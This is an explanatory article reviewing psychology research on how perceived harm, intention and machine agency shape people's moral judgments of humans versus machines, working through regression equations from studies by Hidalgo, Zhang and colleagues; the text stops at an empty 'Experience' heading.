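# Perceived agency and the weight of harm and intention in moral judgments of machines

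## Harm, intention, wrongness and perceived agency

When people judge how wrong an act was, they usually consider how much harm it did and what the actor meant to do. Psychologists have studied how much each of these matters since Jean Piaget's work with children in the 1930s, almost always using stories about humans. In the past decade or so, they have begun to use similar stories about robots or computer programs to see whether people judge them in the same way.

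If a delivery driver swerves to avoid a falling tree, loses control of the van and seriously injures a pedestrian, most people would call it an accident and judge the driver leniently. If the driver steers at the pedestrian in order to injure him, the injury is the same but the act seems far worse. The same two cases can be described with a self-driving system in control of the van. People may then look mainly at the injury, in which case they should judge the accident and the attack more similarly. Or intention may count just as much, provided the system is described as intending the injury. Reviewing earlier experiments in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) found conflicting results on this question and on whether people blame machines more or less than humans.

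People might also judge a machine more by its intentions, and less by the harm it causes, if they think it can plan and control itself. Whether a machine can really be guilty of anything is a separate question from how people judge it.

### What respondents rate

*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) used the story of the falling tree, among others, and asked people to rate how morally wrong, how harmful and how intentional each action was. The harm and intention ratings measure *perceived harm* and *perceived intention*, which are distinct from the harm and intention the experimenter wrote into the story. For example, two people can read that a pedestrian suffered a serious injury and rate the harm differently. The ratings can also affect each other, since people more readily call a side effect intentional when it is harmful.

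*Wrongness* is a judgment of the act, while *blame* is a judgment of the actor, usually of how much blame he or she deserves. The two often, but not always, go together. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, gives the example of Hal and Peter, who drink at the same bar, drive home drunk and lose control on the same icy roads. Hal hits a tree, and Peter hits a girl playing in the snow. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a fine of $250, while Peter faced between two and a half and 15 years in prison. Their acts seem equally wrong, but few people would fine Peter $250 or send Hal to prison for years.

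"Intention" also covers several things that a story can describe separately. Cushman cites a standard philosophical definition on which an outcome is intentional when the actor both foresaw and desired it, and some philosophers add that it must come about in the way the actor planned. A driver who speeds down a crowded street because he is late knows that he may hit someone, but he doesn't want to. A driver who hates his neighbour and runs him over by accident had the desire without the knowledge. Neither driver intended the injury. The distinction matters for machines because a story can easily describe a program as calculating a high risk of injury, which is something like knowledge, while leaving it unclear whether the program wanted anything.

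### How people judge other people

Cushman's experiments vary these elements independently. In one story, a woman called Jenny is welding in a sculpture class while her partner holds the metal. The versions differ in whether Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she believes that the heat will travel down the metal and burn it, and whether the hand burns. Cushman wrote all eight combinations for each of eight settings. This is a *factorial experiment*, which sets two or more factors independently and tests every combination, so the effect of belief can be separated from the effect of desire. One group of 160 people rated how wrong the behaviour was, and another 160 rated how much blame the agent deserved. A second experiment used the same stories with questions about permissibility and punishment.

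The table gives the share of the variation in ratings that each factor explained.

| Judgment | Belief that harm will follow | Desire for harm | Harm actually occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

These shares exaggerate the contrast a little. Each factor had two versions in equal numbers, so the sizes of the effects are proportional to the square roots of the shares. By this measure, Jenny's belief changed wrongness ratings between four and five times as much as the burn did, and blame ratings about one and a half times as much. The burn had a small but statistically detectable effect on wrongness ratings.

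As May (2014) points out in *Moral Judgment and Deontology*, intention has a stronger effect on ordinary judgments of wrongness than on judgments of blame. This is awkward for consequentialists, who hold that the rightness of an act depends on its effects and typically say that intentions matter for blame and not for wrongness. It also means that a study of machines that measures blame may get a different result from one that measures wrongness, even if nobody treats machines in a special way.

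Cushman proposes that two mental processes explain why blame depends on the outcome so much more than judgments of wrongness do. In the first, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and in the second, they start from an act and examine the mental states behind it. Judgments of wrongness rely mainly on the second process, while blame and punishment rely on both.

A third experiment tested this with a case in which Jenny's partner lets go of the metal in time, but then picks up a different piece of hot metal and gets burned anyway. When Jenny had been trying to burn her partner, people blamed her less in this case than when nobody got hurt, though one would expect them to blame her at least as much. Cushman's explanation is that when there is a burn, people look for its cause, find the other piece of metal, and so blame Jenny less. When there is no burn, they have no cause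 to look for and judge her by her bad intention. Ratings of wrongness dropped only slightly, and the relative importance of belief, desire and outcome in them barely changed.

*The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment* (Young, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) used a simpler design with two factors, the actor's belief and the outcome. In the best-known story, Grace spoons white powder into someone else's coffee. The story varies whether she believes the powder is sugar or poison, and which it actually is. Of the four combinations, the two that matter most here are attempted harm and accidental harm. In the attempted harm, Grace believes the powder is poison, but it is sugar and nothing happens. In the accidental harm, she believes it is sugar, but it is poison and the other person dies.

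Most people condemned the attempt and largely, but not completely, excused the accident. *How We Read People's Moral Minds* (Young, 2011) reports that people judged Grace more harshly for the accidental poisoning than for serving real sugar, although she meant equally well both times. The outcome could explain this difference, but so could Grace's false belief that the poison was sugar. Young and other researchers therefore wrote a new version in which Grace makes the same mistake but the co-worker forgets to drink the coffee. People judged this Grace more like the one who killed someone than the one who served sugar, apparently because they thought she should have known better.

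The current review of this research, by Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, accepts that wrongness depends largely on mental states and that blame and punishment also depend on outcomes. It adds that people infer more negligence when harm is severe, so some of what looks like a reaction to harm is a judgment about carelessness. According to the review, the outcome still has a direct effect after researchers allow for this inference, especially on punishment.

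### Agency and experience

Moral judgments of machines are more complicated because people may not think that a machine has mental states at all, or may think it has some kinds but not others. The usual starting point is *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), which surveyed people about 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. In each survey, respondents compared the characters two at a time on one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans. They completed 2,399 surveys in all.

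A statistical analysis of which capacities went together produced two dimensions. *Perceived experience* is how much people think an entity can feel, and it covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven other items. *Perceived agency* is how much people think an entity can plan, act and exercise self-control, and it covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Respondents rated God high in agency and low in experience, and the baby the reverse. But experience accounted for 88% of the variance and agency for 8%, so the capacities mostly rose and fell together across the characters.

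Respondents rated Kismet as having moderate agency and almost no experience. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, describe its agency as between that of a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child, and its experience as about that of a dead person. The description that respondents read may have raised the agency rating. As printed in *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), it presents Kismet as a "sociable" robot that picks up social signals and answers with its gaze, face and voice, which comes close to two of the seven items that make up agency. When Ladak and colleagues asked 975 Americans to rate 14 real AI systems on a scale from 0 to 100, the highest-rated system, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, got only about as much agency as the lowest-rated animal.

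Gray and colleagues also asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment if both had caused a person's death. Across the 13 characters, deserved punishment correlated strongly with agency (r = 0.82) and only weakly with experience (r = 0.22). In the Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), Kurt Gray compared this to the insanity defence, which also makes punishment depend on what the offender was capable of. Some correlation with agency is unsurprising, because one of the agency items is the ability to tell right from wrong.

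### Weight and level

People who see more agency in a machine don't necessarily give more weight to its intentions, as simple arithmetic shows.

Suppose that people rate harm (H) and intention (I) from 0 to 4 and wrongness (W) from 0 to 100, and that their ratings of human actors fit this invented equation:

W = 10 + 4H + 6I + 2HI

A *moral function* is an equation that predicts wrongness from perceived harm and perceived intention. The *weight* of harm is its slope, the amount by which W changes when H rises by one unit. Here it is 4 + 2I, so an extra unit of harm adds 4 points of wrongness for a pure accident (I = 0) and 12 for a fully intentional act (I = 4). The weight varies because 2HI is an *interaction term*, which lets the weight of one factor depend on the level of another. Similarly, the weight of intention is 6 + 2H.

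Some people also judge everything more harshly than others do. Researchers can account for this with *subject fixed effects*, which in this example would replace the shared constant of 10 with a separate constant for each respondent.

The table uses the van example, with an assumed harm rating of 3 for the injury. It compares the judgment of the human driver with two hypothetical ways of judging the self-driving system.

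| | Accident (H = 3, I = 0) | Attack (H = 3, I = 4) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: 10 + 4H + 6I + 2HI | 22 | 70 | 48 |
| Machine, higher level: 20 + 4H + 6I + 2HI | 32 | 80 | 48 |
| Machine, changed weights: 10 + 8H + 3I + 2HI | 34 | 70 | 36 |

In the middle row, people judge the machine more harshly by adding 10 points to everything it does, but harm and intention count as much as before. In the bottom row, harm counts for more and intention for less, so the scores for the accident and the attack are closer together.

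A researcher who presented only the accident story would find the machine judged more harshly in both rows, and would have no good way to tell the rows apart. Presenting only the attack story would be worse, because the human and the machine both get 70 in the bottom row, so people would seem to treat them alike. To measure the weights, a study needs acts that differ in intention and acts that differ in harm.

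Likewise, if people give a machine 10 more points of blame regardless of what it does, the level of blame is higher, but the weights of harm and intention are unchanged.

People might also doubt that a machine can fully intend anything, and rate the attack at 2 for intention where they gave the human a 4. The human equation then gives 46 instead of 70, with the same weights. People judge the machine less harshly because they see less intention in what it did, not because they give intention less weight.

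The weights of harm and intention can change when people judge other people. Kupfer and colleagues describe experiments in which respondents judged harmful acts while a second task occupied their attention. They could still tell which harms were accidental, but they condemned the accidents more harshly. That fits a drop in the weight of intention better than a failure to notice whether the harm was intended.

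A term with perceived agency (A) alone, such as 5A, changes only the level of a judgment, raising or lowering it by the same amount whatever the harm (H) or intention (I). To shift weight from harm to intention, A must multiply both of those ratings, with a negative coefficient on A × H and a positive one on A × I. The survey by Gray and colleagues could not have detected either interaction, because in its question about punishment every character had caused a death and respondents were not told whether any of them had meant to. The correlation of 0.82 is therefore evidence only about the level of deserved punishment.

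## The view that humans are judged by intentions and machines by outcomes

In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) argue that people weigh harm and intention differently when the actor is a machine. They summarize this as "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes." Hidalgo (2021) took the idea to a wider audience through the World Economic Forum in *Trusting machines versus humans. We must understand the difference*.

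### The stories

The evidence comes from the judgments of 5,904 people in the United States on more than 80 short stories. The researchers recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In one story, an excavator digging up a building site goes through a grave that nobody had noticed. Some people read that a driver was operating the excavator, and others that it was autonomous. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the human or the machine versions, so people who disliked technology were equally likely to end up in either group, and nobody could compare the two versions directly. Each person judged seven or eight stories, and about 150 to 200 people judged each version.

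The example that best fits this view is a scenario in which a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people. A politician or an algorithm can either save half the town for certain or try to evacuate everyone, with a 50 percent chance of success. When the evacuation failed and many people died, respondents liked the politician more than the algorithm and rated the politician's decision as less harmful and morally better. They also preferred the politician when the evacuation succeeded, but they judged the two about equally when the decision-maker took the safe option. The results were similar for scenarios with a forest fire or a hurricane.

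Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people give the politician credit for trying to do the right thing, while an algorithm that fails at the same task just looks defective. This seems plausible, but their measure of intention doesn't capture whether the motive was good. They asked how *intentional* the action was, and people rated the politician and the algorithm similarly in the failed rescue. Somebody who deliberately tries to save a town and somebody who deliberately tries to destroy it could both get the maximum score.

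### The moral function

To look for a pattern across the stories, the researchers plotted each one by perceived harm, perceived intention and wrongness in what they call a *moral space*. Harm and intention run from 0 ("not at all") to 1 ("extremely"). Wrongness runs from 0 ("extremely right") to 1 ("extremely wrong"), so 0.5 is neutral and lower ratings express approval. In some of the accident stories, the average wrongness rating was slightly below 0.5 for the human and slightly above it for the machine.

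They then fitted this moral function, plus a constant, to more than 27,000 individual responses:

W = B1·H + B2·I + B3·H·I

They left out the stories about privacy and lost jobs, which had not included all three questions. Fitting the function separately for each kind of actor by ordinary least squares (OLS), the standard way of fitting a regression, gave these results:

Machines: W = constant + 0.345H − 0.168I + 0.303HI

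Humans: W = constant + 0.182H − 0.163I + 0.513HI

The table works out the weights of harm (B1 + B3·I) and intention (B2 + B3·H) for low, middling and high values.

| Weight | Machines | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, when I = 0 | 0.345 | 0.182 |
| Harm, when I = 0.5 | 0.497 | 0.439 |
| Harm, when I = 1 | 0.648 | 0.695 |
| Intention, when H = 0 | −0.168 | −0.163 |
| Intention, when H = 0.5 | −0.017 | 0.094 |
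| Intention, when H = 1 | 0.135 | 0.350 |

When an act is purely accidental, harm affects moral judgments of machines almost twice as much as judgments of humans. The difference shrinks as perceived intention rises and disappears at an intention of about 0.78, above which harm affects judgments of humans slightly more. For the most harmful acts, going from no intention to full intention adds 0.135 to the judged wrongness of a machine's act and 0.350 to that of a human's, about 2.6 times as much. For harmless acts, intention has practically the same effect on judgments of both.

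These differences are the strongest part of the case. In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo points out that if people were simply harsher on machines, the surfaces that represent the two equations would be parallel. They aren't, so a difference in level can't fully explain the results. The differences also remained when the researchers added subject fixed effects, so they aren't due to a few unusually severe respondents. The weight of intention at maximum harm rose to 0.198 for machines and 0.398 for humans, still a ratio of about two to one, and the point at which harm starts to weigh more for humans moved from 0.78 to 0.86.

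But the slogan describes the equations only loosely. Intention ratings predict how people judge other humans less well than someone who had only heard the slogan would probably expect. Alone, they explain 2 percent or less of the variance in wrongness, for humans as well as machines. Harm alone explains more than 40 percent for both. A model with harm, intention and their interaction explains 48 percent for humans and 43 percent for machines.

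In the human equation, an extra unit of intention adds more wrongness than an extra unit of harm only if the harm rating is at least 0.67 higher than the intention rating, which happens almost only in severe accidents. In the machine equation, it never happens. Harm therefore usually has the larger weight for humans too, at least on these scales. The view that humans are judged by intentions and machines by outcomes depends instead on the interaction term. People react more strongly to harm when they perceive more intention, and this effect is stronger when the actor is human.

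In the same Scientific American article, Hidalgo goes further than the book and says that people judge machines in a way "wherein intent is irrelevant". This is about right for moderately harmful acts, because the weight of intention in the machine equation is zero when harm is around 0.55. It is an overstatement for the most harmful acts, where intention still makes people judge machines more harshly.

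### Good deeds on the same scale

The negative coefficients on intention seem to imply that people think better of an act when it is deliberate, which is what one would expect for some of the stories. The researchers included good deeds, such as successful rescues and managers who corrected a biased hiring process, and people presumably give more credit for a good deed that someone meant to do. More credit means a lower score on a scale that runs from right to wrong.

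Three invented cases show how this affects the regression. One manager deliberately makes hiring fairer (intention 0.9, wrongness 0.1). Another deliberately rejects every Hispanic applicant (intention 0.9, wrongness 0.9). A driver hits a dog by accident (intention 0.1, wrongness 0.5). The best straight line for predicting wrongness from intention is flat, so intention explains none of the variance, even though intention makes the first manager look better and the second look worse. The real data have a similar shape, with ratings of unintentional acts clustered around neutral and ratings of intentional acts spread out towards both ends of the scale.

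This would explain why intention alone accounts for so little of the variance and why its coefficients are negative. The coefficient on I alone gives the weight of intention when harm is zero, and many of the acts with little harm were good deeds. As harm rises, the interaction term outweighs the negative coefficient. Intention starts to make an act look worse when harm reaches about 0.32 for humans and about 0.55 for machines.

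Combining good and bad deeds in a single equation may cause another problem. People don't seem to judge them by the same rule, so the equation may not describe either kind of judgment well. In *Which Matters More*, Li, Xiao and Sun (2025) gave 623 people stories about harming someone and 628 people stories about helping someone, all with human actors. Blame depended much more on intention than on outcome, with slopes of 0.70 for intention and 0.26 for outcome on a common scale. Praise depended more on the outcome.

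It's less clear that the good deeds caused the difference between humans and machines. If people had given humans more credit for deliberate good deeds, the intention coefficient should have been more negative for humans than for machines, but the two coefficients are almost identical.

In a later study, Zhang and colleagues, who include Hidalgo, fitted the same equation to nine stories about accidents, mistakes and wrongs, and asked respondents only how wrong each action was. The coefficient on intention turned positive, at 0.372 for humans and 0.216 for machines. This would be expected if good deeds had made the earlier coefficient negative, though the respondents were British and some details of the stories had changed as well. Harm still had a larger coefficient for machines (0.334) than for humans (0.204), and the interaction term was again larger for humans (0.226 against 0.158).

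With these numbers, the view that humans are judged by intentions and machines by outcomes is much closer to literally true. At nearly every combination of ratings, intention outweighs harm for humans and harm outweighs intention for machines. However, the result for machines depends on the method. With subject fixed effects, the coefficients for machines are 0.256 on harm and 0.255 on intention, so the two count about equally. Intention still has a larger coefficient for humans, at 0.379.

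### How much intention people see

The 2021 book's second principle is about how much intention people see in an act. According to Hidalgo and colleagues, ratings of human intention are *bimodal*, meaning that people tend to see either a lot of intention or very little. Ratings of machine intention are *unimodal*, with a single cluster in between. In the City Journal interview *Man Judging Machine*, Hidalgo says that people either think a person did something on purpose or excuse them completely. He says people see less intention in machines overall but don't fully excuse machines for accidents.

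In two of the four car accident stories, a pedestrian or a dog suddenly gets in front of a supermarket's delivery vehicle. The other two are versions of the falling-tree story, with a pedestrian or a dog as the victim. People rated the driverless car's action as slightly *more* intentional than the human driver's, and as more harmful and morally worse. People also gave the machine higher intention ratings in the excavator story. The book's explanation is that people see an accident as bad luck when a human is involved and as an error when a machine is.

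Stories about discrimination show the opposite pattern. In one, an audit finds that a new hiring manager or hiring algorithm never selects candidates from one ethnic group, even when they are equally qualified. In another, a university recruiter or an algorithm is biased against applicants from that group. People thought the humans had acted more intentionally and were more responsible than the algorithms, and tended to judge the humans slightly more harshly. When the manager or algorithm had instead made an unfair process fairer, people were generally more willing to promote the human. In the City Journal interview, Hidalgo says people tend to take improvements made by machines for granted.

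This second principle can make people harsher on humans even when the weights are the same. Under the human equation, an extra 0.2 of perceived intention adds 0.07 to the wrongness of a maximally harmful act. Hidalgo and colleagues say that differences in perceived intention mostly explain why people are harsher on humans in cases of unfairness, but don't explain why people are harsher on machines in cases of physical harm. The accidents are therefore better evidence of a change in weights. But people also rated the machine's accident as more harmful, which would make it seem worse even with the weights unchanged.

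In a review of the book, Ho combines the two principles, writing that people tend not to ascribe intention to AI and therefore judge it more by outcomes. The regression doesn't support this explanation, because it estimates the effect of harm at a given level of perceived intention, and even in pure accidents harm affects judgments of machines more than judgments of humans. In the car accidents, people also saw slightly more intention in the machine than in the human.

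The discrimination stories also fit poorly with the view that humans are judged by intentions and machines by outcomes. People attributed clearly different amounts of intention to the humans and the algorithms, but their moral judgments differed only a little. The book concludes that in unfair cases people judge the outcome and not the intention. It compares this to *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, a 1971 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer's policies could be illegally discriminatory whatever the employer had intended. If the book is right, people judge human managers by outcomes too when the case involves discrimination.

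Two of the most harmful stories don't fit the general pattern either. People usually judged humans more harshly when harm and wrongness were both high, but in these two they judged the machine more harshly. In one, a police officer or a computer vision system shoots a foreign businessman after mistaking him for a terrorist. In the other, a police ambush of a drug cartel turns into a shoot-out in a place full of innocent people. Hidalgo and colleagues think people judge machines more harshly for physical harm and humans more harshly for unfairness. This makes the regression harder to interpret because many of the stories about physical harm are accidents, while discrimination looks more deliberate. Some of the apparent difference in weights could really be a difference between injuring people and treating them unfairly.

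The researchers acknowledge a more basic weakness in their model. It uses people's ratings of harm and intention to explain their ratings of wrongness, but telling people that the actor is a machine changes all three. The harm and intention ratings are themselves reactions to the story and may not cause the judgment of wrongness. The researchers therefore call this use of the ratings a "heroic assumption", meaning one that even the people who use it would consider untrue. They still think the model captures a real difference in how people judge humans and machines, but they describe it as a crude approximation and the slogan as a simplification.

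An experimenter can avoid this problem by controlling the intention and the outcome directly. Merz and Terrucha do this in *Do Intentions Influence Judgments in Human–AI Decision-Making?* with the "trembling hand" game, in which a decision-maker can mean well and still produce an unfair result. Participants then decide how much to punish a human or an AI. In the preliminary results, punishment depends mainly on the outcome, and intentions make only a marginal difference, which appears for human decision-makers. This supports the view that people judge machines by outcomes but gives little support to the view that they judge humans by intentions. When the outcome was unintended, participants punished humans and AIs about equally, whereas in the book's accident stories they were harsher on machines. Part of the disagreement may come from measuring punishment, because even when people judge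 humans, outcomes affect punishment much more than they affect judgments of wrongness.

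## The view that perceived agency shifts the weight from harm to intention

Zhang and colleagues argue that people weigh harm and intention differently for humans and machines because of the kind of mind they perceive in a machine, particularly how much agency it seems to have. On this view, when a machine seems better able to plan and act, people judge it more as they would judge a human, giving less weight to how much harm it did and more to what it intended. The study first appeared in October 2022 and then in the proceedings of a conference held in Budapest in September 2023.

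The 2021 book by Hidalgo and colleagues couldn't settle whether perceived agency shifts the weight from harm to intention, because it compared humans with machines, which differ in many ways besides agency. For example, people may think that a machine is replaceable, or that it should never make mistakes. Comparing machines with each other removes most of these differences.

### Why agency might matter

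The argument starts from the 2007 survey of mind perception, in which respondents rated the robot Kismet lower than adult humans in both agency and experience, so either difference could explain why people judge machines differently.

Gray and colleagues asked people which of two characters deserved more punishment and which one it would be more painful to harm. Answers about punishment depended mostly on agency, while answers about harm correlated strongly with experience (r = 0.85) and weakly with agency (r = 0.26). Gray and colleagues connected this to Aristotle's distinction between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, who can have right or wrong done to them. People judge a machine that injures someone as a moral agent, so its agency should matter more than its capacity to feel.

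In a more recent study, Ladak and colleagues looked at which AI systems people saw as moral agents, and found that perceived agency and perceived experience predicted this about equally well. The link with agency was weaker for AIs than for other entities, and the link with experience was stronger. These findings are only correlations, and seeing a machine as a moral agent isn't the same as giving weight to its intentions. Still, they give less reason than the 2007 survey did to expect that agency alone would matter.

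Zhang and colleagues also draw on *Holding Robots Responsible*, in which Bigman, Waytz and colleagues predicted that people would hold robots more responsible for harm as robots came to seem more aware of their situation, more capable of intention and freer to act. Bigman and colleagues use "intention" in a fairly limited sense. They doubt that people will see desires in a robot, but think people do see robots as believing that an action will have a certain outcome. This is close to what Cushman calls belief, which mattered more than desire in judgments of how wrongly humans had acted.

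More responsibility would only be a change in level, however. Zhang and colleagues predict a change in weights, which they write as two inequalities:

dW/dI (high agency) > dW/dI (low agency)

dW/dH (high agency) < dW/dH (low agency)

Here dW/dI is the weight of intention and dW/dH is the weight of harm. If experience also makes people judge machines more like humans, the same two inequalities should hold for machines with high and low experience.

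A shift from harm to intention is plausible because intention seems to matter less when a machine was only carrying out instructions than when it could have planned something else and stopped itself.

### The experiment

Zhang and colleagues recruited 719 people in the United Kingdom and kept the responses of 625. They randomly assigned participants to five conditions, in which the actor was always called Alice. Alice was a human in one condition and a machine in the other four. The researchers described the machine as having high or low agency and high or low experience, in a two-by-two factorial design.

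The nine stories included the one about the falling tree, with Alice in control of the vehicle. Respondents rated the wrongness, harm and intention of each act on five-point scales. The four machines received 4,563 sets of ratings, or about 125 people per machine if everyone judged all nine stories.

Random assignment matters here because people disagree about how much agency a given machine has. In the 2007 survey, Gray and colleagues found that Republicans saw less agency in Kismet than Democrats did. However, they ran 234 such comparisons, and some of the 23 significant ones were probably due to chance. A study that compared people who saw a lot of agency in a machine with people who saw little might be comparing people with different politics. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by changing the machine's description.

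It's hard to describe agency without also suggesting experience, so the researchers asked six more questions about mental capacities from the two dimensions to check how people had understood the descriptions. Some capacities belong much more clearly to one dimension than others do. In the 2007 analysis, self-control correlated at 0.97 with agency and only 0.18 with experience. Planning correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.55 with experience, and thought at 0.73 and 0.68. Someone who reads that a machine can think may therefore suspect that it can also feel.

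*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) used a very similar design in four experiments with 2,702 people, describing an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Calling an AI sentient raised its perceived autonomy more than calling it autonomous raised its perceived sentience.

If the same thing happened with Alice, it shouldn't have biased the comparison of high and low agency much, because both groups included machines with high and low experience. But it would make the effect of experience harder to interpret, since a machine with more feelings would also seem to have more agency.

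### The regression

Zhang and colleagues began with one equation for the human and one for all four machines together, which had the larger coefficient on harm for the machines and on intention for the human. The human equation, with its constant, serves as the benchmark:

H: W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI

They then expanded the machine equation so that agency (A) and experience (E) could change each of its weights:

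W = constant + b1·H + b2·I + b3·HI + A(b4·H + b5·I + b6·HI) + E(b7·H + b8·I + b9·HI)

A is 1 for a machine with high agency and 0 for a machine with low agency. E works the same way. A and E never appear on their own, so the ordinary regression predicts the same wrongness for all four machines when harm and intention are both zero.

The table shows the coefficients, with an asterisk for those that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

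| Term | Ordinary least squares | With subject fixed effects |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0.380* | 0.394* |
| I | 0.222* | 0.445* |
| H × I | 0.070 | −0.082 |
| A × H | −0.165* | −0.270* |
| A × I | −0.120 | −0.317* |
| A × H × I | 0.310* | 0.403* |
| E × H | 0.089* | −0.127 |
| E × I | 0.174 | −0.215 |
| E × H × I | −0.170 | 0.314 |

The first three rows describe a machine with low agency and low experience. Adding the three rows that contain A to these gives the coefficients for a machine with high agency. The coefficient on harm, for instance, falls from 0.380 to 0.380 − 0.165 = 0.215. The ordinary regression explains 28 percent of the variance in wrongness and the version with subject fixed effects explains 50 percent, which suggests that some respondents were much more severe than others.

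To simplify the equation, the researchers kept only the terms that were significant in both columns. This removed every term with experience in it. It also removed A × I, although its coefficient is negative in both columns, which is the opposite of what the predicted shift towards intention would require. With the coefficients from the ordinary regression, they arrived at these equations:

High-agency machine: W = 0.198 + 0.215H + 0.222I + 0.310HI

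Low-agency machine: W = 0.198 + 0.380H + 0.222I

The low-agency equation has no interaction term, so a given amount of harm makes the act worse by the same amount whether or not the machine intended it. For the high-agency machine, as for the human, harm counts for more when the act is intentional.

Zhang and colleagues describe the difference as a move away from a utilitarian or consequentialist philosophy, in which outcomes determine what is wrong. This slightly overstates how much people judge low-agency machines by outcomes. Going from no intention to full intention still adds 0.222 to the judged wrongness of such a machine's actions, more than half of the 0.380 added by going from no harm to maximum harm.

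### Accidents, attacks and failed attempts

The next table uses the three equations to predict how wrong people would consider different acts. The last row uses the median ratings in the experiment, 0.4 for harm and 0.2 for intention.

| Act | Human | High-agency machine | Low-agency machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless accident (H = 0, I = 0) | 0.161 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| Severe accident (H = 1, I = 0) | 0.365 | 0.413 | 0.578 |
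| Failed attempt (H = 0, I = 1) | 0.533 | 0.420 | 0.420 |
| Severe deliberate harm (H = 1, I = 1) | 0.963 | 0.945 | 0.800 |
| Median ratings (H = 0.4, I = 0.2) | 0.335 | 0.353 | 0.394 |

Agency has the largest effect when the harm is severe and accidental. People judge the low-agency machine much more harshly than the human, by 0.213, but the gap is only 0.048 for the high-agency machine. When the harm is severe and deliberate, people are more lenient towards the low-agency machine than towards the human, and the high-agency machine is again much closer to the human.

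People judge a machine with more agency less harshly for an accident but more harshly for an attack, so a general preference for machines with more agency couldn't produce this pattern. Full intention worsens the judgment of the most harmful act by 0.598 for a human, 0.532 for a high-agency machine and 0.222 for a low-agency machine.

The result is different for the failed attempt, which, like Grace's failed poisoning, is the clearest case of bad intentions counting on their own. The two machines get the same score, and people judge both less harshly than the human. In these equations, then, agency makes people care more about intention only if there is some harm. It would be more accurate to say that weight moves from harm to the combination of harm and intention. The researchers similarly conclude that the interaction of the two becomes more important.

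The table also assumes that people see the same amount of intention in each actor, but a machine with more agency may well seem to act more intentionally. Suppose respondents rate the intention behind a severe accident at 0 when the machine has low agency and at 0.2 when it has high agency. The predicted wrongness for the high-agency machine then rises from 0.413 to 0.519, still below the 0.578 for the low-agency machine. If the intention rating rose above about 0.31, people would judge the high-agency machine more harshly, even though they gave less weight to harm in accidents. The predictions of Bigman and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues could therefore both be right, and which effect was larger would depend on how much extra intention people saw.

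### How the weights change

For a low-agency machine, the weight of harm is always 0.380. For a high-agency machine, it is 0.215 + 0.310I, so it depends on how intentional the act seems. The two are equal when

0.215 + 0.310I = 0.380

which gives I = 0.53. Below this point, harm counts for less when a machine has high agency, as the researchers predicted. Above it, harm counts for more. For a fully intentional act the weight of harm is 0.525 for a high-agency machine, well above the 0.380 for a low-agency one.

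Zhang and colleagues reply that the median intention rating was only 0.2, so their prediction holds for most of the judgments in the experiment. This is true, but the result depends on using stories in which people mostly saw little intention. With more stories about deliberate harm, more ratings would have fallen above the break-even point, where the prediction about harm is wrong.

The weight of intention is 0.222 for a low-agency machine and 0.222 + 0.310H for a high-agency one, where H is harm, so it is greater for the high-agency machine whenever there is any harm.

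The table gives the weights at the median ratings, including those from the equation for all four machines together.

| Actor | Weight of harm (at I = 0.2) | Weight of intention (at H = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.249 | 0.462 |
| High-agency machine | 0.277 | 0.346 |
| All machines | 0.366 | 0.279 |
| Low-agency machine | 0.380 | 0.222 |

At these ratings, harm matters more than intention for the low-agency machine but less than intention for the high-agency machine, which is literally the shift that the view claims. High agency closes about four fifths of the gap between the low-agency machine and the human in the weight of harm, but only about half of the gap in the weight of intention.

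The medians of 0.2 and 0.4 don't fit a scale of five evenly spaced answers from 0 to 1, which would be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They would fit if the researchers had numbered the answers from 1 to 5 and divided by five. In that case 0.2 was the lowest possible rating, at least half of the judgments were that the act was not intentional at all, and the accidents with I = 0 in the table of predicted wrongness lie slightly outside the data. This wouldn't change the order of the results. With I = 0.2, a severe accident scores 0.485 for a human, 0.519 for a high-agency machine and 0.622 for a low-agency machine.

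### The distance between humans and machines

Zhang and colleagues also wanted a single number for how similarly people judge a human and a machine. Each moral function can be drawn as a surface above a square, with harm along one side, intention along the other and wrongness as the height. The researchers calculated the volume between the human surface and the machine surface:

D = ∫∫ |W(human) − W(machine)| dH dI

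Both integrals run from 0 to 1. Because the area of the square is 1, D is the average gap between the two judgments over all combinations of harm and intention. The bars keep gaps in opposite directions from cancelling out, which matters for the low-agency machine because people judge it more harshly than a human for accidents and less harshly for attacks.

The average gap from the human was 0.0675 for low-agency machines and 0.0298 for high-agency machines, so high agency reduced the gap by more than half. But even the larger average is only about 7 percent of the 0-to-1 scale. The gap was much larger in some cases, such as 0.213 for a severe accident.

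Nearly all the improvement comes from harmful acts. When harm is zero, the average gap is about 0.047 for both kinds of machine, because the two machine equations are then identical. At maximum harm, the average gap is about 0.096 for low-agency machines and 0.020 for high-agency machines. The largest remaining gap for the high-agency machine is 0.113, for the failed attempt.

The distance also counts every combination of harm and intention equally, although low intention ratings were much more common than high ones. This doesn't exaggerate the effect of agency. At the median ratings, the gap falls from 0.059 for the low-agency machine to 0.018 for the high-agency machine, a larger proportional reduction than in the average.

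### Experience

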